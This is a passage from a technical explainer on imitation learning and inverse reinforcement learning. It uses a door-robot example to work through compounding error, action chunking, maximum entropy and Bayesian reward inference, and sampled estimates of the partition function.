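This calculation does not depend on the number of steps. A bad policy has more chances to go wrong in a longer run, but a longer recording also has more steps at which it can be ruled out. The clone in the earlier example, with its 1% error rate, departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs, so it would have almost no chance of matching 1,000 recordings. A failed run of H steps can still incur a loss of H, so the total loss may grow in proportion to the horizon, but no longer with its square.

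The argument requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step. If each step had its own policy, chosen from a million, there would be a million to the power H combinations to rule out. The share of failed runs that the argument allows would then grow with H, and the quadratic penalty would return. The argument also requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. The kart controller probably didn't meet this condition, since a weighted sum of 1,425 colour values can hardly reproduce how a person steers. This would help explain why extra expert laps made no difference.

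### Copies that cannot match the expert

Researchers call a policy class misspecified if it does not contain the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) defines misspecification error as the part of the error that remains for this reason, no matter which algorithm is used or how much computing power it has. Real learners are nearly always misspecified to some degree. For instance, no language model reproduces its human writers exactly.

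Errors can then build up again, even with discrete actions and log loss. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes simple cases in which ordinary next-token training amplifies a small mismatch over the length of a text. With enough data, a learner could in principle avoid this, but it might need an impractical amount of computation. Changing the training method can help, though the paper proves a limit on how much any efficient algorithm can gain.

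Interaction with the environment doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Some efficient methods learn a reward and then have the learner practise from states the expert visited, so that it doesn't waste time exploring elsewhere. This makes sense if the learner can eventually behave like the expert, but a weaker learner may do best with a different approach, which could take it through states the expert never visits.

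A common cause of misspecification is that the expert sees more than the learner. Developers often train an expert in simulation with access to the exact position of everything, then train a second policy to imitate it from camera images. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting loss of reward. Let ε_h be the average probability that the learner's best guess about the true state at step h is wrong. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, a copy that reasons correctly from what it sees loses at most 2Σε_h. If the best guess is right 99% of the time at each step, the bound for a 10-step run is 0.2.

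Song and colleagues tested such copies on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. As they added more random noise to the motors, imitating the all-seeing expert did worse compared with ordinary reinforcement learning from images. Imitating an expert trained with extra motor noise could work better than imitating one trained for the actual conditions, probably because the noise-trained expert's actions change more smoothly from one state to the next.

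An all-seeing expert also never has to look for anything. If a corner blocks the door robot's view, the robot should slow down and look round it, but an expert that already knows where the person is will drive straight on. DAgger can't correct this, because the expert's labels contain no examples of looking.

### Small steering errors that grow exponentially

The argument for discrete actions is based on counting exact matches between the copy's actions and the expert's. A language model can choose the same token as the writer, but a robot that steers at 12.01° when the expert steers at 12° does not match. By this measure, even a very accurate copy with continuous actions is wrong at nearly every step, so we need to know whether the small differences grow or fade.

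Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the copy's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the system is stable and the expert's actions are deterministic and vary smoothly with the state. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all.

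A one-dimensional example shows how a copy can go wrong in such a system. Let x be the robot's distance in metres from the middle of a corridor, and let the next position be 0.5x + u, where u is the steering. With no steering, the distance halves at every step. The expert steers by −0.3x, so each distance is a fifth of the previous one. But the expert is almost always in the middle of the corridor, where x and u are both close to zero, so the recordings contain little information about how the expert steers anywhere else. A copy that steers by +0.6x fits the recordings almost as well as the expert's own rule, but it makes each distance 1.1 times the previous one. A deviation of one millimetre then grows to nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

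A learner could avoid this failure by not steering at all, so the proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, to rule out that option. Either expert would destabilise the other's system, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the expert's recorded actions poorly. No smooth policy can both imitate well and remain stable in both systems.

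The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a smooth policy based on the current state, even if the policy adds random noise that doesn't depend on the state. This includes inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment. The expert is as smooth and simple as the copy, so misspecification is not the cause. But the theorem is about the worst case, and many robots may never encounter a system like the ones in the proof.

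More complicated policies can avoid the exponential error. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of these difficult systems, plain regression drifted far off course. A diffusion policy did better, and carrying out actions in sequences of four or eight helped further. Both random steering and no steering eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system corrected itself when left alone. But if a system is unstable without control, no policy class or algorithm avoids the exponential error, so the learner needs different data. Behaviour cloning then works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path.

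### Disturbing the expert on purpose

One way to spread the runs out is to disturb the expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations and trains the learner on how the expert responds. In the corridor, when a random push leaves the robot 10 centimetres off centre, the expert steers back by 3 centimetres, and a policy of +0.6x no longer fits the demonstrations.

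Zhang and colleagues proved that adding this noise keeps errors from growing exponentially, even if the system is unstable by itself, as long as the expert can stabilise it. The noise can have the same fixed strength in every direction, and nobody has to run the learner or label its mistakes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise matched the results of more elaborate methods that collect data in rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because its early policies were so poor that the states they reached were of little use.

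Adding noise therefore seems a good first choice where DAgger would take too much of the expert's time, but whether it is safe depends on the task. A simulated humanoid can fall over without harm, but pushing a real robot at random while it passes a person could be dangerous.

### Predicting several actions at once

Zhang and colleagues also analysed action chunking, in which a policy predicts several future actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before the next observation. Nearly all recent robot policies do this, including the ACT and diffusion policies in Cowling's experiments.

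Chunking can prevent error from growing exponentially in a system that is stable without control. Suppose the copy in the corridor makes its usual mistake in the first of eight actions and gets the other seven right, which here means hardly steering. The first action increases the deviation by 10%. The next seven don't react to the deviation, so it halves seven times and is below 1% of its original size when the copy makes its next observation. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because the policy outputs only target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them.

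Developers had usually given other reasons for chunking. People's movements are correlated over time, so a policy that outputs a whole sequence might imitate them more consistently. A policy that decides less often has fewer opportunities to go wrong, which effectively shortens the task's horizon. Predicting further ahead might also help the network learn more useful features.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested these reasons with delayed policies in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*. A delayed policy makes a new decision at every step, like an ordinary policy, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It therefore doesn't commit to a sequence of actions or shorten the horizon. If it performs as well as chunking, neither can be essential to chunking's benefit.

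The main test used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The researchers trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions and used the predictions in different ways. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the best chunk length or delay for each benchmark. The last four rows are tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic.

| Benchmark | Latest view, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
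|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the policy with the older view did better than chunking and much better than the policy with the latest view. Part of the reason is that the observation from ten steps earlier, half a second at the recording speed, best predicted a person's action. In one task, people reached for a drawer handle and then paused before pulling. As with the pauses in Cowling's recordings, the latest view alone doesn't show when to move, but an observation from before the pause shows when the arm arrived. Demonstrators whose actions depend on more than the present state are called non-Markovian.

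This can't be the whole explanation, because chunking did not generally help most on the tasks where an older observation predicted the person's actions much better. Lazzati and colleagues attribute another part of the benefit to compounding error. When a robot is drifting off course, its earlier observations are closer to the demonstrations than its latest one. In their worst-case analysis of smooth systems, an ordinary policy's error over H steps can grow like 2^H, while chunks or delays of k steps limit the growth to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For a run of 100 steps and a k of 50, that limit is 2,601, compared with about 10^30 for the ordinary policy. Chunks and delays only help, however, if the policy can still predict the expert's actions accurately k steps ahead.

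Training on sequences did improve the network's features compared with training on single actions, but training directly on delayed actions gave the same benefit.

On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only part of the advantage of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an ensemble effect. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on. It uses each kind of prediction in turn as it works through a chunk. This resembles a group of models, each trained on different information. When the researchers chose the delay at random at every step, the success rate came close to that of chunking on every benchmark. Random delays also matched or exceeded chunking in three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 runs per task and method.

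The comparison with an ensemble is imperfect. Ensembles often average their members' predictions, but averaging the delayed predictions gave only 42.2% success on Tool Hang, compared with 71.8% for choosing one at random. A true ensemble of separately trained policies improved on chunking everywhere, raising success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. The findings on delay hold at 15 to 20 actions per second, but at 50 to 60, delayed policies matched chunking only when each decision covered a short sequence of five actions.

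### Looking again sooner

Chunks and delays both make a robot slower to react. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of ten actions leaves the door robot without a new view for half a second, and a policy with a ten-step delay always acts on a view that is half a second old. If the person steps into the robot's path, either could make it react too late.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied when a policy needs to carry out many actions between observations. The policies received the last two camera frames, predicted 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new frames. In the central experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. One scripted demonstrator acted only on the current and previous states. A second followed the same script but added some human habits, such as pauses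 of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg.

Policies trained on the first demonstrator did best when they observed the scene after every action, while those trained on the second, or on a human, did best when they carried out several actions between observations. In three other tasks, replacing the human with a demonstrator without hidden habits had the same effect. The failures of the short-sighted policies fit this explanation. An arm would line up the leg repeatedly without inserting it, because two frames don't show how long it has been lining it up.

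Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the simple script, policies did best when they took four actions between observations, which suggests that compounding error matters when data are scarce. The best number of actions changed only slightly between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, also had little effect on that number. For the demonstrator with human habits, the corrections contained the same pauses and repeated attempts, so the policy couldn't learn from them when to stop waiting.

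Zhang and colleagues found that long chunks helped on Tool Hang even though their expert acted only on the current state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the small training set increased the compounding error, or that keeping only the successful runs of an expert that succeeded about 70% of the time introduced hidden dependencies. The amount of data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues, with 50 demonstrations per task, saw more signs of compounding error than Zeng and colleagues did with 200 or more. Nobody has yet varied both factors across the same set of tasks.

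If missing history is the problem, a policy given a longer history should need fewer blind actions. Longer histories have often made clones worse, partly because they make it easier to copy the previous action. To counter this, Zeng and colleagues processed older frames with a separate image network and hid the output of the recent-frame network 30% of the time during training. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with human habits, the best policies used 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions between observations. They succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

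The effect also appeared on real two-armed robots that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle or slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper. Policies given two frames did best when they carried out eight actions before looking again, while those given eight frames did best with two actions and succeeded more often overall. Each setting had only 20 trials. A robot tipping out pills has to stop as soon as the first one falls, which is difficult if it has to finish eight actions before looking again.

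## Inferring the reward behind successful behaviour

Corrections, added noise and action chunking can keep a copy close to its demonstrations, but the door robot has no demonstrations from B. To choose a route there, it must estimate how the demonstrator weighs extra steps against passing close to someone. Let w_step be the reward for each step and w_near the additional reward for each step beside the person. The earlier penalties of 1 and c correspond to w_step = −1 and w_near = −c. The algorithms below differ in how they estimate these two numbers from the ten recorded runs.

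### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an idealised case in which the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's complete policy, and the demonstrator always acts optimally. Let V(s) be the average total discounted reward from state s onwards under that policy. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of taking an action in s is the reward of s plus the discount factor γ times the average V of the possible next states. The reward of s is the same for every action, so only the average V of the next states affects which action is best. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show in a few lines that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

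V depends on the rewards in a simple way. If R is the list of rewards for all states and P* is the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, then V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R. Write P*(s) for the row of that table that belongs to state s, and P_a(s) for the corresponding row when the agent takes action a instead. The condition becomes

(P*(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every state s and every other action a.

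We assume that the demonstrator chooses the long route at A and that there is no discount. After the first step of the long route, four steps remain, so V = −4. After the first step of the short route, the robot is beside the person with two steps to go, so V = −2 − c. The condition is −4 ≥ −2 − c, or c ≥ 2, as before. Written with the two weights, the condition is 2·w_step − w_near ≥ 0, and half of all possible pairs of weights satisfy it.

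A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is then 0 everywhere, but it makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that separates the demonstrator's policy most clearly from the alternatives. The margin in a state is the left-hand side for the best alternative action. Their method maximises the sum of the margins over all states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, subject to the condition. It also caps the size of each reward, since doubling all the rewards would double the margins. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the λ penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

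The linear programme always returns an answer, but the answer may be strange. Adapted to the door example, it would maximise 2·w_step − w_near − λ(|w_near| + |w_step|), with both weights between −1 and 1. For λ below 1, the solution is w_near = −1 and w_step = 1, which penalises being near people and rewards walking. For λ between 1 and 2, it is w_near = 0 and w_step = 1, which rewards walking and takes no account of people. Above 2, both weights are zero again. The long route has two more steps than the short one but only one fewer beside the person, so rewarding walking widens the margin more than penalising closeness by the same amount.

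Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, excluded the zero reward by requiring every margin to be at least 1, then chose the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values. They proved that if a learner has to estimate the dynamics from samples, a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk), for n states and k actions, is enough to find a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true dynamics. The number also grows as the best achievable margin shrinks, and no finite number is enough if that margin is zero. But a reward that makes the policy optimal may still be the wrong reward. At A, their rule gives w_near = 0 and w_step = 0.5, which again ignores the person.

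The tenth run causes a different problem. An optimal demonstrator who sometimes takes the short route and sometimes the long one must find them equally good, so c has to be exactly 2. A method that assumes perfect behaviour can't use how often each route was taken, so the result would be the same if the demonstrator had taken the short route nine times out of ten.

### Matching feature expectations

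Abbeel and Ng matched the demonstrator's feature expectations instead of identifying the reward. The match doesn't have to be exact. If the reward is linear in the features, a close match guarantees nearly the same average reward. Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ the learner's. Then

|w · μ − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, provided that the distance between μ and μ_E is at most ε.

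The ten demonstrations average 0.1 steps beside the person and 4.8 steps in total. A learner that takes the short route 15% of the time averages 0.15 and 4.7, a distance of 0.11 from the demonstrations. The absolute values of the weights −3 and −1 add up to 4, so the difference in reward can be at most four times that distance, about 0.45. The actual difference is only 0.05, because taking fewer steps partly offsets the penalty for passing the person more often.

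Their algorithm builds up a set of policies until some mixture of them matches the demonstrator:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the set and return to step 2.

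A simpler version of the algorithm sets the weights to the difference between μ_E and the closest point it has reached so far. If it starts with a policy that always takes the short route, with feature expectations of 1 and 3, the weights are w_near = 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and w_step = 4.8 − 3 = 1.8. Under these weights the long route earns 9 and the short route 4.5, so the next policy always takes the long route. A mixture that picks the long route with probability 0.9 at the start of each run matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. The weights used to find the long-route policy give a positive reward for each step, but this doesn't matter for runs from A.

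The guarantee applies only to runs that start where the demonstrations start, so it doesn't cover B. Planning from B with the weights −0.9 and 1.8 would send the robot on the detour because those weights reward walking itself. If the true reward also depends on something outside the features, the learner can lose reward in proportion to the size of the omitted part.

Abbeel and Ng also worked out how many demonstrations are enough. The number depends on the number of features k but not on the number of states. With 95% probability, 200k · ln(40k) demonstrations are enough to come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward. For the 64 features of their grid experiment, this is about 100,000 demonstrations. In the experiment, a few were enough to come close, so the formula is far too pessimistic for planning data collection.

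Maximum-margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) instead looks for a single reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than every alternative, by a larger margin when the alternative differs more from the demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that this works poorly when no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. The door demonstrations are an example, because any reward that makes the long route clearly better also makes the tenth run a mistake.

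### Maximum entropy

Mixtures of policies can handle imperfect behaviour, but Ziebart and colleagues saw that matching feature expectations often doesn't determine which mixture to choose. Suppose a pillar stands on the long route from A, and the robot can pass it on either side in the same number of steps. The features don't distinguish between the sides, so a policy that always passes on the left matches the demonstrator's averages just as well as one that alternates.

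Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, which means the most random one, among all those that match the observed averages. In this case it divides the 90% equally between the two sides of the pillar. If f(ζ) is the list of feature totals along a path ζ, the solution always has the form

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The weights come out of the calculation as the multipliers that enforce the match, and they act as a reward. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each additional unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. A demonstrator who follows this rule usually takes the better route and sometimes takes a worse one, especially if it is only slightly worse.

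The weights that match the averages are also the ones that give the demonstrations the highest probability. The average negative log-likelihood is ln Z − w · f̄, where f̄ is the list of observed feature averages. Its gradient is

expected features − observed features.

If the model spends more steps beside the person than the demonstrator did, the gradient for w_near is positive, so gradient descent lowers that weight. When dynamics are deterministic, the loss has no suboptimal local minima.

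### Nine runs in ten

Leave out the pillar and treat the two routes from A as the only paths. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(2·w_step − w_near), and the demonstrations put it at 9 to 1. So

2·w_step − w_near = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

Gradient descent from zero, with a step size of 1, goes as follows.

| Updates | w_near | w_step | Long route at A | Expected steps beside the person | Expected steps |
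|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 4.000 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 88.1% | 0.119 | 4.762 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.84 | 89.1% | 0.109 | 4.781 |
| limit | −0.44 | 0.88 | 90.0% | 0.100 | 4.800 |

With both weights at zero, the model takes each route half the time, so it averages 0.5 steps beside the person and 4 steps in total. The gradient is (0.5 − 0.1, 4 − 4.8) = (0.4, −0.8), and subtracting it gives the weights in the next row. The final weights reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, but they reward the robot for walking. Other weights fit just as well, because there is only one equation for two unknown weights. Gradient descent stops at the solution nearest to where it started.

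| w_near | w_step | Long route at A | Detour at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| −4.20 | −1 | 90% | 55% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 90% | 99% |
| −0.44 | 0.88 | 90% | 98% |

The detour at B has four more steps than the short route and one fewer beside the person, so the log-odds of taking it are 4·w_step − w_near. If w_step is 0, the robot takes the detour as often at B as at A. If w_step is −1, it takes the two routes at B about equally often. More runs from A would give a more precise estimate of the 9 to 1 ratio, but they would never distinguish between the reward weights in these rows.

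The loss here is the same function of the long route's probability that behaviour cloning minimises at A. A clone has separate adjustable probabilities for A and B, and no demonstration constrains the one for B. In the maximum entropy model, the same two weights determine both probabilities, so the demonstrations at A at least restrict the prediction at B to those given by pairs of weights on a single line.

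The designer can use outside knowledge to remove the tie. Steps use time and battery power, so the designer may fix w_step at −1 and let gradient descent adjust only w_near. The equation then has the single solution w_near = −2 − 2.20 = −4.20, so c is 4.20, just above the value of 4 at which the detour becomes worthwhile.

Demonstrations from B can also remove it. If the demonstrator takes the detour in five runs out of ten, then 4·w_step − w_near = 0. Subtracting the equation for A gives w_step = −1.10 and w_near = −4.39. The negative w_step, inferred from behaviour alone, means that walking reduces the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general version, in which demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

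### Soft values and the causal form

Real tasks have too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end. They give each final state a value of 1, then calculate Z(s) for each earlier state s, which is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to a final state. The probability of an action in s is the share of Z(s) that comes from paths starting with that action.

Their calculation is exact if the result of every action is certain. With random results they use an approximation, which assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. Suppose the robot can squeeze past the person through a narrow gap. Half the time the person steps aside and the reward is 0, and half the time they collide and the reward is −10. Waiting always gives a reward of −3. The approximation averages the exponentials of the two outcomes, which makes the gap worth ln(0.5·e⁰ + 0.5·e⁻¹⁰) =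 −0.69, and a robot that follows it takes the gap 91% of the time. Even a reward of −1,000 for a collision would leave this value at −0.69, because the calculation in effect treats the good outcome as something the robot could choose.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL. It maximises the randomness of each action given only what has happened up to that moment, so the action can't depend on how later chance events turn out. The solution follows from the soft Bellman equations:

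Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the second over the actions. The equations now take an ordinary average over chance outcomes, so the gap is worth −5 and the robot takes it only 12% of the time. Ordinary Bellman equations, which describe an optimal agent, use the largest Q instead of the logarithm. The supplement to *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a version with a temperature λ, V = λ ln Σ exp(Q/λ), which approaches the ordinary one as λ approaches zero.

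With w_near = −4.20 and w_step = −1, the long route at A has Q = −5 and the short route has Q = −7.20. The soft value is V = ln(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷·²⁰) = −4.89, and the probability of the long route is exp(−5 + 4.89), or 0.9 before rounding. The complete method is a loop around this calculation:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations.
2. Choose starting weights and calculate the reward of each state and action.
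3. Go backwards through the task with the soft Bellman equations to get the policy.
4. Go forwards from the demonstrations' starting states, multiplying the policy's probabilities by those of the dynamics, to find how often the policy visits each state. Add up the features of those visits.
5. Subtract the observed features from the expected ones, move the weights a small step against the difference, and return to step 3 until the two match.

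Each round solves the whole task again, which is the main obstacle in large environments and the reason researchers developed neural and adversarial versions.

V is higher than the best Q because it includes the alternatives. A second, equally good action adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the value of a state. This affects what the learner infers. If the designer's map includes both ways round the pillar, two long routes share the 90%, and each need only be 4.5 times as likely as the short route. With w_step = −1, the inferred c falls from 4.20 to 3.50, although the demonstrator's behaviour is unchanged. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a broader family of models because the standard one has a limited ability to capture the structure of a network of states.

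### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS over 12 weeks. Their road map had more than 300,000 segments and 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. The result of a turn at a junction is certain, so the causal correction would make no difference. The team assumed all drivers had the same weights and only the destination changed between trips. The variety of trips helps to separate the weights, just as runs from B do for the robot.

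They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. One competing method chose the fastest route. Another, the action-based model, gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q*, where Q* is the total reward of taking that action and then acting optimally.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched over at least 90% of the distance |
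|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Ziebart and colleagues found the improvement statistically significant, but most of the gain over the fastest route comes from learning the drivers' preferences at all, since the action-based model achieved much of it. The gap between the two models was wider when they had to give the probability of a route. The maximum entropy model gave the real route, on geometric average, almost three times the probability that the action-based model did.

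The two models differ where roads fork. Suppose one road goes straight to the destination, while another soon divides into two, and all three routes are equally good. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits the probability equally between the two roads at the first junction, so the undivided route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order, so the same routes can get different probabilities. This makes the action-based model an awkward description of how people choose whole routes, though it is easier to use one decision at a time.

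### A distribution over rewards

Maximum entropy IRL returns a single set of weights, and from ten runs this can look more certain than it is. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability for every candidate reward. It starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what the designer believes before seeing any demonstrations, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the recorded actions. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual likelihood as

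P(D | R) = Π exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

with the product over all recorded state-action pairs and the sum over the actions available in each state. This is the action-based model with an added coefficient β for how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection.

For the door, suppose each step has a reward of −1, β is 1, and the designer considers every c from 0 to 10 equally likely. Each long run then has a likelihood of p = 1/(1 + e^−(c−2)), and the short run has 1 − p. Multiplying the ten likelihoods together and rescaling gives a 90% chance that c is between 2.9 and 7.1. There is a 68% chance that c is above 4, which would make the detour at B worthwhile. Averaging over c gives a 62% chance that the demonstrator would take the detour, compared with 55% from the single best estimate. If the demonstrator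 took the long route in 90 runs out of 100, the 90% range for c would shrink to between about 3.7 and 4.8.

The width of that range reflects only the small number of runs. The value of β matters at least as much, and learners usually treat it as known. The demonstrations at A determine the product β(c − 2) = 2.20. If the demonstrator is more consistent than assumed and β is 2, the best estimate of c is 3.10, and the predicted probability of the detour falls to 14%. If β is 0.5, c is 6.39 and the probability is 77%. Fixing the step cost therefore determines the prediction at B only if the designer also knows how consistently the demonstrator chose. If the step cost is also unknown, the distribution stays spread out along the line of tied weights however many runs from A the learner sees, and the prediction at B depends on the prior. This is still an improvement over gradient descent, which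 picks one point on that line without showing that the others fit equally well.

The calculation for the door takes one line because the two routes have known lengths. In general, Ramachandran and Amir's method has to sample thousands of candidate rewards and solve the task again many times along the way. Bajgar and colleagues start with Q* instead, because recovering the reward from it takes a single step:

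R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

At A, for example, the long route has Q* = −5 and the best value after its first step is −4, so the reward for that step is −1. A neural network learns an approximate distribution over Q*. On 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five short demonstrations, the network's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. An earlier fast method was badly overconfident, and its intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. The network's policies earned 71% of the difference between random and optimal play, compared with 75% for a slow sampler used as the standard.

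### Choosing which demonstration to request

Active IRL uses the learner's uncertainty about the reward to choose the most informative demonstration to collect next. Given the distribution over c from the ten runs, another run from A would provide about 0.06 bits of information about c on average, and a run from B about 0.16 bits. B is more informative because plausible values of c give very different predictions there, while at A the demonstrator would probably take the long route whatever the exact value of c.

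Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule Reward-EIG, for expected information gain. They also developed a second rule, PAC-EIG, for learners that only need to act well. Once the robot is sure that c is above 4, it should always take the detour at B, and a more exact figure would not change what it does. PAC-EIG therefore targets information about whether the current policy makes a mistake that loses a lot of reward in any state. The goal is a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its shortfall from the optimal reward is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

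An earlier rule, from 2023, requested runs through states where the expert's next action was hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid where this rule fails because one cell, the "jail", has no way out. All actions in the jail are equally useless, so the expert's choice is completely unpredictable and contains no information about the reward. The earlier rule requested a demonstration from the jail every time, so its demonstrations provided no useful information. Both new rules led to an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 versions of the grid.

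One version of PAC-EIG gives more weight to the states the policy visits often. On random 10-by-10 grids with only two possible starting cells, it reached an optimal policy within 50 requests, each for a single action, and did clearly better than the other rules. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG performed about as well as Reward-EIG and an older rule that selects states where the policy might lose the most. On 8-by-8 grids where runs could start anywhere, that older rule roughly matched the new ones, so the advantage depends on how much of the environment is irrelevant to the task.

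PAC-EIG is guaranteed to succeed eventually, even with an expert who makes mistakes, but the bound on the number of requests is extremely loose. It exceeds two billion for a grid of 100 cells with four actions and a 10% chance of failure. The 2025 experiments also used small grids with known dynamics. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 work used the faster Bayesian method to make active requests possible in a simulated lunar lander, where both Reward-EIG and the older rule did substantially better than requesting demonstrations from random states.

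## Inferring rewards when the task is too large to solve repeatedly

Maximum entropy IRL has to solve the whole task again after every small change to the reward. For the door robot, each solution takes a few sums. A robot arm with seven joints has 10^14 states, even if each joint is limited to a coarse grid of ten positions and ten speeds, and the backward calculation would have to cover all of them every time the reward changed. The calculation would also need the dynamics, which nobody can write down exactly for a gripper handling a plate.

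Several methods avoid solving the task repeatedly by improving the behaviour only slightly between changes to the reward, or by first learning something other than the reward. Not all of them produce a reusable reward.

### Estimating from sampled runs

The expensive quantity in the maximum entropy model is Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from runs that the robot carries out. If the robot's current controller produces a run τ with probability q(τ), then Z is approximately the average of

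exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

over the sampled runs, where R(τ) is the total reward of the run. Dividing by q corrects for the controller's own habits.

With w_step = −1 and w_near = −4.20, exp(R) is 0.00674 for the long route from A and 0.00075 for the short one, so Z is 0.0075. If the controller takes the long route in 90% of runs, a sample of either route gives an estimate of 0.0075 for Z, so one run is enough. If it takes the long route in only 1% of runs, a batch of ten will usually contain no long run, and the estimate is then 0.00076, about a tenth of the correct value. A good estimate therefore requires a controller that already behaves well under the reward.

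Guided cost learning trains the two together:

1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Carry out a few runs and add them to the earlier samples.
3. Adjust a neural network that calculates the reward, so that the demonstrations earn more and the samples earn less. Samples with a large exp(R)/q count most.
4. Improve the controller by one limited step of reinforcement learning under the new reward, and return to step 2.

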